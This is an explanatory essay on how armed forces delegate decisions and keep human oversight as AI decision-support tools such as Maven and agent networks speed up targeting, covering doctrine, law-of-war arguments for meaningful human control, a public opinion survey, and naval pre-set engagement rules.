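# Human oversight of decentralised military operations when AI speeds up decisions

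## How armed forces delegate decisions, and what AI speeds up

A commander cannot make every decision in a military operation, so armed forces have rules and habits for passing decisions down to the units that carry it out. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects these practices because it shortens the time between seeing something and being able to act on it. Software sorts sensor data, proposes targets and drafts plans, and some drones find their own way to a target after losing their radio link. Armed forces want this speed, but they also want front-line units to act on their own initiative and senior leaders to keep oversight. Oversight here means that a responsible person can understand what a force is doing, direct it, stop it and examine its actions afterwards. It is unclear whether armed forces can have all three when the units are human-machine teams, in which machines do some of the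 work or make some of the decisions.

### Command and control

The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) defines command and control as a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over the forces they have for a mission. Command is the authority to decide and give orders, while control is the means of directing and adjusting forces as they act, such as reports, radio links, staff officers and, increasingly, software. An armed force can centralise one and decentralise the other, and much of its doctrine is about how far to do so.

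Whether a headquarters makes decisions itself or delegates them, someone in the organisation always faces uncertainty. Kikuchi (2025), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, takes this point from the historian Martin van Creveld. A headquarters that takes over decisions its subordinates would usually make reduces its own uncertainty but increases theirs. If it lets them decide, it has to accept knowing less about what will happen. Some of the hopes for military AI are, in effect, hopes of escaping this trade-off.

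### The decision cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist, described fighting as a repeated sequence of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. Boyd was talking about "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s. But according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he still described a plain line of four steps in 1989 and didn't need a sketch of the loop until the early 1990s, for a last briefing.

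Boyd believed that tempo wins fights, but the later sketch gives the central place to orientation. A commander's orientation comes from culture, past experience and current events. It governs which observations seem to matter and which courses of action come to mind at all. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) argues that the popular version of the loop neglects orientation. In that version, the faster side wins because the slower side keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

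*Speed versus Quickness* illustrates the difference with an example. Side A prepares a deception slowly and methodically while monitoring what side B believes. B runs through its own decision loop quickly and acts fast, but in the wrong direction. When the real threat appears without warning, B falls into confusion. B had the faster cycle, but Boyd would still have given the advantage to A, because A controlled the pace and shape of events.

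Johnson reports criticisms that the loop is too simple, hard to test and of little use outside air-to-air combat, but replies that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think, never as a tested theory. The analogy is useful here because it shows where software can enter. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes uses for AI at every step. AI filters and fuses sensor data while a force observes, and picks out correlations and likely developments while the force orients. It simulates the options while a commander decides, and guides uncrewed vehicles while the force acts.

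AI's help with orientation is easy to overlook. If a program has already picked out what is relevant and suggested what it probably means, the officer making the decision starts from an interpretation that a model produced from past data, and may never see other interpretations that the model left out.

### Mission command

Under mission command, the superior states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve the purpose. The practice goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes its appearance largely to technology, which let armies move so fast and over such distances that nobody could direct a whole battle from one place. Boyd, who admired the German practice, described it as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's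 intent and the superior grants wide freedom over the means in return.

The opposite approach is detailed command, in which subordinates follow specific instructions and check with their superiors when something changes. A commander using this approach might order a company to cross a certain bridge at four in the morning. In a mission-type order, the commander would tell the company to keep enemy reinforcements out of a town until noon, explain why that matters to the division, and forbid artillery fire near the hospital. If the bridge had been destroyed, the company would have to call headquarters under the detailed order, but could look for a ford on its own under the mission-type order.

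The commander's intent makes this workable. It is a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when their orders don't cover a situation. According to Kikuchi's account of US Army and Marine Corps manuals, commanders should write it themselves rather than leave it to their staff, and a subordinate should normally also understand the intent of the commander two levels up. Under these manuals, subordinates should exercise "disciplined initiative" within the bounds of that intent, and superiors and subordinates should trust each other. Soldiers build this trust through repeated close contact. Without it, superiors start to specify methods, and mission command turns back into detailed command.

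Whether an armed force delegates decisions during an operation depends on whether the units that carry it out choose the method. NATO's definition, "centralised intent with decentralised execution", can hide this, because troops at the front always carry out the action. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that execution is decentralised even in the Russian army, the usual example of detailed command.

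The US Army adopted mission command in the 1980s, and the Marine Corps did so in its reforms after Vietnam. The Army revised its mission command manual in August 2019 (Stenson and Crisco, 2019, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*). The Navy and the Air Force adopted the approach only after 2010, a change Kikuchi attributes largely to China and, to a lesser extent, Russia. Both countries' forces would probably attack American headquarters and communications early in a war, and units that wait for orders from a headquarters they cannot reach would be unable to act.

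### The Air Force formula

Of the American services, the Air Force started furthest from delegated decision-making. Aircraft are scarce, in demand everywhere and dependent on one another. A bomber that leaves the United States to strike a target in the Middle East needs fuel from a tanker belonging to a different command and directions from a radar aircraft over the region. Airmen had also long favoured central control because of the bad American defeat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in 1943, which they blamed on each air unit answering to the ground commander it supported. By the Gulf War of 1991, a single air commander directed all military aircraft and the Tomahawk cruise missiles, under a doctrine with the slogan "centralized control, decentralized execution".

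In 2021 the U.S. Air Force replaced the slogan with a longer one, "centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution". Its *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution* presents this as a framework for rapidly changing conditions. In *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, Mulgund, writing from inside the Air Force staff, explains the reasoning and what each level decides.

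The air component commander, the one officer responsible for airpower in a theatre, exercises centralised command. The commander sets the intent, divides aircraft and weapons among the tasks, coordinates with other theatres, and decides which authorities to delegate and under what conditions. Subordinate headquarters, such as the lead wing of a force scattered over several rough airfields, exercise distributed control. They refine the plan to fit local events, coordinate nearby fires, intelligence and supplies, and carry on if they lose contact with the main air operations centre. Decentralised execution means that people on the scene, such as a strike formation leader, an air battle manager or a forward air controller, decide how to carry out their tasks.

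Two devices link the levels of command. One is conditional authority, under which a wing commander might have permission to strike certain kinds of target once contact with headquarters has been down for a stated time. The other is command by negation, under which subordinates act as they see fit unless a superior forbids it. Mulgund acknowledges that neither works everywhere. Mission-type orders suit situations where the planning assumptions are likely to stay true. Nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, covert action and politically delicate missions may need central direction through to execution. So may high-value and time-sensitive targets, even though armed forces most want speed when a target will soon disappear.

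The U.S. Air Force kept the three-part formula as its framework for delegating authority when it rewrote its command and control manual in January 2025, according to its *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-0.1, Command and Control*.

### One strike, from detection to assessment

The kill chain is the military's term for the process from detecting a target to destroying it. Most of the American kill chain now runs through, or alongside, the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts cope with drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the software's functions in detail, and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) sets out the human steps around it. Together they make it possible to follow a single strike, such as one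 on a mobile missile launcher that has just left its shelter.

The process begins with data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals, often in incompatible formats. Maven combines the data on one map. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model trained to recognise military objects finds the launcher in the imagery and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst, the first person to act in this process, then confirms or rejects the model's label.

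A confirmed launcher still has to be approved as a target. The command's intelligence directorate keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of places such as schools, and the commander's options depend on it. Any error in these records carries through unnoticed to every later step.

The next step is matching a weapon to the target, traditionally the job of a specialist called a weaponeer. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could make the strike, and an operator can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. In the Iran war of 2026, the system also drafted courses of action covering the direction of attack and the munitions, according to remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A lawyer advises, a person with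 the authority to approve the strike does so, and a user can send the order from the same screen that showed the yellow box. Operators then watch the drone or satellite feed to judge the effect. If the launcher has survived, the chain starts again.

People, then, confirm the label, advise on the law, choose among the options, give the order and judge the result. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage. His statement covers only the last step, and at nearly every earlier step software has already selected and ordered what the person looks at.

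AI saves the most time on the tedious parts of targeting. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about speed and staffing, and it gives no error rates. Twenty people can give each target as much attention as 2,000 could only if the software has taken over the work that did not need people.

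Maven later gained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which let analysts ask it questions in ordinary English. The models can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplied Maven's vision models, credited the language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, the Pentagon official James Mazol said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

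### The Agent Network

Maven's users mostly have to decide what to look at. The Pentagon's next step is to use AI agents, which can search for information themselves. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) listed an "Agent Network" among seven priority projects, with a remit "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

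The Department of War launched its Agent Network in June 2026, with its Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. The network is built on Palantir's command and control software, which is also the basis of Maven, and a younger company, Lumbra, supplies technology for coordinating the agents. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department also says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

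If the department's account is accurate, its agents only advise commanders. The assurance covers selecting targets and striking them, the two acts people worry about most. It does not explain how the agents decide which developments to bring to a commander's attention or which options to leave off the list, and a commander cannot choose an option that is not listed. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Defense Department intelligence security official who does not work on the network described a rush across the department to build agents and said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The official thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

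### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Maven and the Agent Network are decision-support systems, which sort information, propose targets or plans, or rank options for a person who decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has activated it. The Pentagon has a separate directive, number 3000.09, for such weapons. Georgia Tech (2026) compares automated weapons to better eyes and arms for a military, and decision support to an addition to its brain. Automated weapons also increase the need for decision-support software, because forces that see farther and hit faster have far more information to process.

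Three phrases describe a person's role in a machine's actions. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it, much as a superior does under command by negation. With humans *out of the loop*, no person can intervene in time. A supervisor who has a stop button but only half a second to use it is therefore out of the loop, even if their formal role is to oversee the machine.

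The phrases are more useful for describing a particular action than a whole machine, because one machine can move from one state to another in flight. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones through a video link, which puts them in the loop. Jamming often cuts the link, and some drones then use AI to acquire the target themselves. The pilot is then out of the loop, even though a person decided to launch the drone and chose where to send it.

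The phrases also don't measure how much the person understood. An officer who studies one target for an hour and an officer who approves forty in an hour are both in the loop. Advocates of "meaningful human control" therefore want the person's part in the decision to be informed and effective.

### Less time to review, and nobody to ask

Faster decision cycles and scattered units both make senior oversight harder, but in different ways. Where a unit has good communications, its headquarters can see the launcher, the ranked options and the drone feed, but has less time to intervene. Staff once spent hours assembling a target file. The process was slow and often wasteful, but it gave senior officers time to ask questions or change the plan. Software that produces the file in seconds removes that delay, and commanders who want the speed will be reluctant to add it back. This shortens the intervention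 window, the time a person has to notice a problem and stop an action before it takes effect. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that when people and machines depend on each other but work at different paces, the technology may end up driving human decisions, even with tight guardrails.

When the enemy has cut communications, the time available for review hardly matters, because no one above the unit can review its decisions. A unit that waits for review anyway may lose its aircraft on the ground. The Air Force therefore uses pre-delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to act within stated limits. This keeps a senior commander's judgement in the operation, but the commander made that judgement about a situation imagined beforehand. Mulgund accepts that the risk of unintended consequences rises when dispersed units lack an accurate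 picture of the wider mission.

American planners expect to meet both conditions in the same war, against an opponent that can jam radios, hit headquarters and move its own launchers quickly. Senior leaders would then have very little time to review what connected units propose, and could not review the actions of units that were cut off until after they had acted.

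## The case for a person approving each use of force

The strictest view of oversight holds that a person who understands the situation must decide on each attack, at or near the time it happens. This implies that armed forces should give up some speed if senior leaders cannot review strikes at the pace machines set, or after the enemy has cut communications. Campaigners, some governments and some legal scholars hold versions of this view. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has supplied much of the legal reasoning. It insists that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, but does not demand human approval for every strike.

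### Meaningful human control

This view is usually called meaningful human control. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the British non-profit Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks.

Article 36 (2016) later set out the two premises behind "meaningful human control". The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. If both are right, people must have enough control over force for it to matter, and "meaningful" refers to that threshold.

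Critics have often pointed out that the term "meaningful human control" does not define where the threshold lies. Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states agreed on what control consists of, and proposed four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person should make a timely judgement and have a chance to intervene. Accountability should cover both the commander and the wider system that produces and maintains the technology. Control weakens as a weapon operates alone over a larger area or for longer, because people come and go and the commander's intent may change.

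Others have since built on the premise about button-pressing. According to the Brussels research group GRIP (2025), the State of Palestine has urged the UN to distinguish meaningful human control from "nominal human input". In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for a moratorium until, among other conditions, the speed and scale of military systems stay within their users' cognitive capacities. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that even the usual idea of meaningful control is too passive, because a user can have every means of control but no obligation to use it. For example, a commander might have a video feed and a stop button but never look at the feed.

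Some people hold this view on moral grounds alone. Al-Monitor's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, objects morally to machines taking lives without human control and judgement. His objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a guest post on the ICRC's blog, adds that people who can neither develop such weapons nor defend themselves against them will suffer most from their use. The legal argument is easier to test because it specifies who has to judge what, and when.

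### The legal argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. The law of war requires attackers to make judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions.
2. These judgements depend on the circumstances at the time.
3. Only people can make them and answer for them.
4. So a person must make them for each attack.

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that the law requires judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify a target, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

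Whether an attack is lawful depends most clearly on circumstances when the target is a person. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law protects the thief from attack if the motive is personal gain, but a thief who is helping the enemy loses that protection for as long as the theft lasts. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look, to a sensor, much like one preparing to shoulder a weapon. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium are among those that treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

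Objects vary more in how often their status changes. A civilian vehicle that soldiers have requisitioned is a lawful target only while they are using it, but a tank or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, and its status rarely changes from hour to hour. Whether an attack would be proportionate can still change, for instance if a bus parks beside the radar. The second step is therefore very strong for people, mixed-use vehicles and cities, but much weaker for a warship on an empty sea.

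The claim that only people can make these judgements combines a point about law with a point about ability. The legal point is solid. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. The advocacy group Article 36 concludes that machines never apply the law. They carry out a process, and a commander must anticipate its results when judging whether the attack is lawful. That duty would remain the commander's even if the software improved.

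The argument about ability is weaker, because it depends on how good the software gets. Some people expect AI to be more impartial and consistent than soldiers. The ICRC's *Outsourcing humanity* (2025), which deals with detention, replies that developers may train a system on biased data and that no algorithm can replace human empathy, discretion or judgement. But human judgement fails too. In 2015 American forces mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target and bombed it, killing 42 people. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, blame inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to positively identify the target. Responsibility is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy for having a person approve each use of force. If software became better than officers at telling lawful targets from unlawful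 ones, the duty to take feasible precautions might require officers to use it, but they would still be responsible for the attack.

The last step is the most contested. In a report by Cottier (2023), a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly calls for universal recognition that lethal weapons operating without meaningful human control can never comply with the law. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues, by contrast, that armed forces can permissibly use some weapons that select and attack targets with no human input or oversight at the time. Someone still decides to launch such a weapon, and whether that decision is enough depends partly on what the law means by an attack.

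### One shot or a whole operation

Under Additional Protocol I, any act of violence against the adversary, even a defensive one, is an attack. The definition does not specify whether ten missiles fired at ten vehicles are one attack or ten. If a whole operation were one attack, a commander could approve it once in the morning, let machines strike all day, and claim to have exercised human judgement over every attack.

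Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, but insisted on some boundary in space, time or concept. Without a boundary, a commander could judge a large operation lawful by its overall expected results even if individual strikes within it broke the law. The group feared that autonomous weapons would gradually broaden the meaning of "attack" until legal judgement moved from the tactical level to the strategic one. It therefore asked for control over "individual attacks". A machine could strike more than once within a bounded attack, but a person would have to make a new judgement before it began another attack.

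The ICRC treats each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander must therefore judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that attackers should assess military advantage from the attack as a whole, and the US law of war manual takes a similar position. The ICRC allows this within limits. If loitering munitions hunt radars as part of a concerted attack on an air-defence system, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to that attack, but must weigh unrelated strikes separately. The states' position concerns how to assess military advantage, so the attacker would still have to verify the target of each strike.

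In the ICRC's view, a commander can make the required judgement in advance only if the weapon has few possible ways to act. It therefore wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, away from civilians, with limits on time, area and number of strikes, and with a person able to supervise and intervene. In August 2026 the ICRC repeated that it was not seeking to ban all autonomous weapons, Al-Monitor reported.

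Scholars also disagree about whether a person must decide on each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, contrast two positions. O'Connell and Asaro insist on a human "near-time decision" to initiate each attack. Roorda thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve control if staff plan properly and choose suitable weapons.

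The best legal argument for having a person decide close to the time of the strike is the duty of precaution, which continues after the order is given. Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once they learn that it would be unlawful. The ICRC infers that instructions issued beforehand are never enough precaution on their own, and that the law may require a commander to choose a weapon that allows human intervention over a faster one that doesn't. This is a problem for any force that relies entirely on authority delegated in advance.

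"Feasible", however, means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A unit with a working radio link can usually keep someone watching, but a unit whose link the enemy has jammed could argue that no further precaution was feasible. The ICRC responds that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse failing to take a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. The legal argument therefore does not establish that a person must approve every strike, but it does require a commander who leaves people out of the decision to explain why no feasible alternative would have kept them involved.

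### Tracking and tracing

Lawyers' accounts of control offer little help in designing a machine that people can control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to fill this gap with an idea from the philosophy of free will, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control". Under this theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons for and against the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the theory into two conditions for machines.

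*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, because being identifiable is not enough to make someone responsible. Being in the loop does not by itself satisfy either condition. A person may be able to stop the last step but have no influence over earlier, more important ones, or may lack the information or mental capacity to respond well.

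A target list made by software is a useful test of the case for human approval. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes two systems that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and calls the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with armed groups. Suppose an army had a similar list of people, ranked by a score that a model calculated from their phone contacts and movements.

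The list would reflect some relevant reasons, since members of an armed group probably do call one another, but it would miss others. A fighter's score might stay high after a wound that made attacking them unlawful, and a cousin who borrowed the fighter's phone might also get a high score. The score would not account for who else was in the building. Engineers could test for these gaps by changing one fact at a time in simulated cases, such as adding a surrender or the arrival of children, and checking whether the recommendation changed. If it didn't, a person would have to take that fact into account before anyone fired.

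It is hard to trace responsibility for a strike when a model scores the possible targets. The officer who approves the strike has signed for it, but may not know which data went into the score or how often it is wrong. The engineer knows how the model works but not whom the army will attack. The person most responsible may be whoever chose the score above which a name is added to the target list, because that person decided how much doubt the army would accept. If that threshold was a default setting that nobody in the army reviewed, responsibility can be traced only to people who never decided how much doubt was acceptable.

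Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as preserving moral responsibility even without constant operational control. A ship's defensive gun that fires only at incoming missiles might meet both conditions even though nobody approves each burst. An officer's approval might meet neither if the officer signs a list without reading it. The philosophical account is therefore good support for requiring that control be "meaningful", but weaker support for requiring approval of every attack. To justify that rule, its advocates must also claim that no system can track the relevant reasons well enough unless a person decides near the time of the strike, which is plausible in a crowded city.

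### When software has already chosen the options

Approval at the end of the process may come too late to be much of a safeguard. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) observes that armed forces now use AI decision support mainly before force is used, in planning and targeting. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a case study of reported Israeli practice since October 2023, argues that the software increasingly helps identify, select and nominate targets, and may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. The officer who gives final approval then judges a target that software has already found and ranked against other options.

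A policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) also warns that such tools may reduce proportionality to a numerical computation. If a screen shows four expected civilian deaths and a limit of five, an officer can compare the numbers in a second. But whether four deaths are excessive depends on the target's military value that day, which the person who set the limit could not have known.

This is a good objection to any rule that requires only a signature at the end. Final approval can still be useful, because the last person to look may be the only one who can see the bus beside the radar. Supporters of human approval can reply that if software shapes the decision at several points, people need to exercise judgement at several points too.

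The ICRC's position on decision-support software is consistent with this reply. Its paper on autonomous weapons does not cover such software, but its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* discusses it at length. The ICRC does not object to commanders using AI and thinks it could help protect civilians, for example by alerting troops to people nearby or recognising protective emblems. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties and treat the result as one source among several. In its view, the software's output may inform a legal judgement but must not replace it. Someone who launches an attack solely on the basis of that output is a "human rubber stamp", and automation bias makes this more likely under pressure.

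Many of the submission's 16 recommendations call for human judgement well before or after the final approval. Lawyers should review a system before its use, considering how people tend to behave when working with it, and again after any change that affects what it does. Commanders should first ask whether a task suits AI at all. Users should check its output against all other reasonably available intelligence. The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. After an operation, users should examine how reliable the output was and how they responded to it, and stop using a system with serious problems until someone has fixed and retested it. The ICRC rules out using AI for nuclear command and control, or for recommendations that feed directly into weapons that target people autonomously.

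Armies already have some checks of this kind. Madison and colleagues describe how subordinates in the American military restate the mission and the commander's intent in a confirmation briefing, and later explain their detailed plans in a back briefing. Both let a commander correct a misunderstanding before a unit leaves, so they would help even if the unit later lost contact. The researchers want meaningful human control to cover command software as well as weapons, because people could otherwise supervise AI outputs without understanding them.

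However, more checks take time and staff, and a targeting cell of 20 people has few officers to spare. The checks also achieve little if nobody at any stage understands the software. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an earlier post on the ICRC's blog, doubted that people could exercise meaningful control at all, partly because of their cognitive limits. A fourth officer looking at the same score would add very little, so the reply is most convincing where the person at the checkpoint has information the software lacks, as an analyst with a second source does.

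### Public opinion in nine countries

Campaigners often say the public wants human control over killing. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested this claim by surveying 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

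Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not involve lethal force: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

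The fully autonomous system received the least support in all nine countries. Averages for four of them show how support fell as people had a smaller role in the decision. The last column gives agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | AI identifies air-strike targets | AI suggests attacks during combat | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide alone |
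|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |

The scale's midpoint is 4, although Jungherr and colleagues give it as 3.5 at one point, and only the British average for the autonomous system fell below 4. The last two columns are hard to reconcile, because people agreed almost as strongly as the scale allowed that machines should never decide alone, yet gave a lukewarm rating to a machine that does. The wording may explain part of this, since the question described a defensive system and didn't mention civilians. About a quarter of British and German respondents gave no rating on that question.

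Support for military AI in general was more closely related to people's views of AI than to their moral views about killing. Across the six uses, support was 0.45 points higher for each additional point of belief in AI's benefits and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to autonomous killing made almost no difference to the overall score (−0.01), but it did reduce support for the fully autonomous system taken alone, with a standardised effect of −0.17. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers.

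Campaigners can fairly say that the public is uneasy about machines that kill without human involvement. They have less public support for extending strict control to target identification, when software may already have narrowed an officer's choices. The survey had no question on whether a person should approve each attack, or whether people would accept a slower military in return.

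## The case for overseeing through orders and limits set in advance

If a person must approve each use of force, a drone team that loses its radio link has to stop attacking, and a team that keeps its link can attack only as fast as someone can review its targets. Some military researchers think this requirement puts human judgement in the wrong place. Senior leaders have never approved every shot that a distant ship or battalion fires. They state a purpose, set limits, decide how much authority to delegate, and hold people to account afterwards. On this view, leaders should govern machines in much the same way and put the most important human decisions into the orders.

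American policy leaves room for oversight through orders and limits set in advance. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no Pentagon rule requires autonomous weapons to have a human in the loop, although officials often cite one.

### Command by negation and Aegis

Rules of engagement are the most familiar limits that armed forces set in advance. They set out when, where and against whom troops may use force. US Army units write their own, and military lawyers review them for consistency with the law of war, according to Madison and colleagues. If the rules allow fire only at people who show hostile intent, a soldier must still judge whether a driver speeding towards a checkpoint is attacking or just hasn't seen it. Before a machine could follow the same rule, someone would have to define hostile intent by signs that its sensors can detect.

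Naval officers at sea have long had to act without asking their superiors first. In a 1915 article quoted by the Navy Warfare Development Command (2001), an American officer named Knox wrote that doctrine should let subordinates act promptly on their commander's intentions "without the necessity for referring each decision to superior authority".

The US Navy now does this through command by negation, described in *JP 3-32*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for joint maritime operations. The officer in tactical command of a naval force assigns functions such as air and missile defence and anti-submarine warfare to subordinate commanders. Each of them must act on a threat without delay and keep the superior informed. Allied navies call the practice "command by veto".

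Under the doctrine, subordinates have the most freedom when they are defending the force against threats that everyone has planned for. Officers who manage shared resources, such as aircraft, carry out tasks but may not start actions on their own, and the officer in tactical command keeps close control of "power projection", which includes strikes on land. A veto is useful only while the action can still be stopped. A superior who gets the report after a missile has left the ship can learn from it but can't prevent the launch.

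Captains delegate further within their own ships. *BATTLE ORDERS*, a set of slides from a US Navy command course, advises captains to write down how much latitude to release weapons they will give the tactical action officer, who fights the ship on the captain's behalf. It also recommends engagement criteria and pre-planned responses for a ship that may go from calm to combat very quickly. According to 19FortyFive, the admiral who led an American carrier strike group in the Red Sea similarly said in 2024 that the group could manage a complex fight without spending much time "sorting things out" because it had set up its airspace controls and restricted zones beforehand.

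Some of these instructions are programmed into machines. The US military began automating parts of air defence after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. By the late 1950s, a computer system called SAGE could track aircraft and show operators which defences were in range, and the operators then ordered the attack. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, automates much more of this process. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a complete system "from detection to kill" whose radar can track more than 100 targets.

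How much Aegis does by itself depends on its settings. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, operators select the weapon and the computer calculates when to fire and where to intercept, but Aegis automates critical tasks when speed matters. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for naval manuals, the manuals must describe what a ship's combat system can do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, so that the crew can write the "ship doctrine" for using it. Under defined conditions, Aegis, the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

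The captain of an Aegis ship exercises judgement by choosing the mode and the conditions. A captain who expects a missile attack might allow automatic fire at anything that flies low and very fast towards the ship, and switch back to manual near a civilian air route. Such a rule can work because few harmless things fly like an anti-ship missile, the crew stays aboard and watches, and there are usually few civilians nearby. Drones that hunt vehicles near a town have none of these advantages. Aegis is therefore good evidence that people can delegate lethal action through settings, but weak evidence that they can do so safely on land.

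### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) introduced that term for applying this approach to AI. The paper proposed that commanders write an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system. The directive would describe the machine and the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the machine to keep records for later review.

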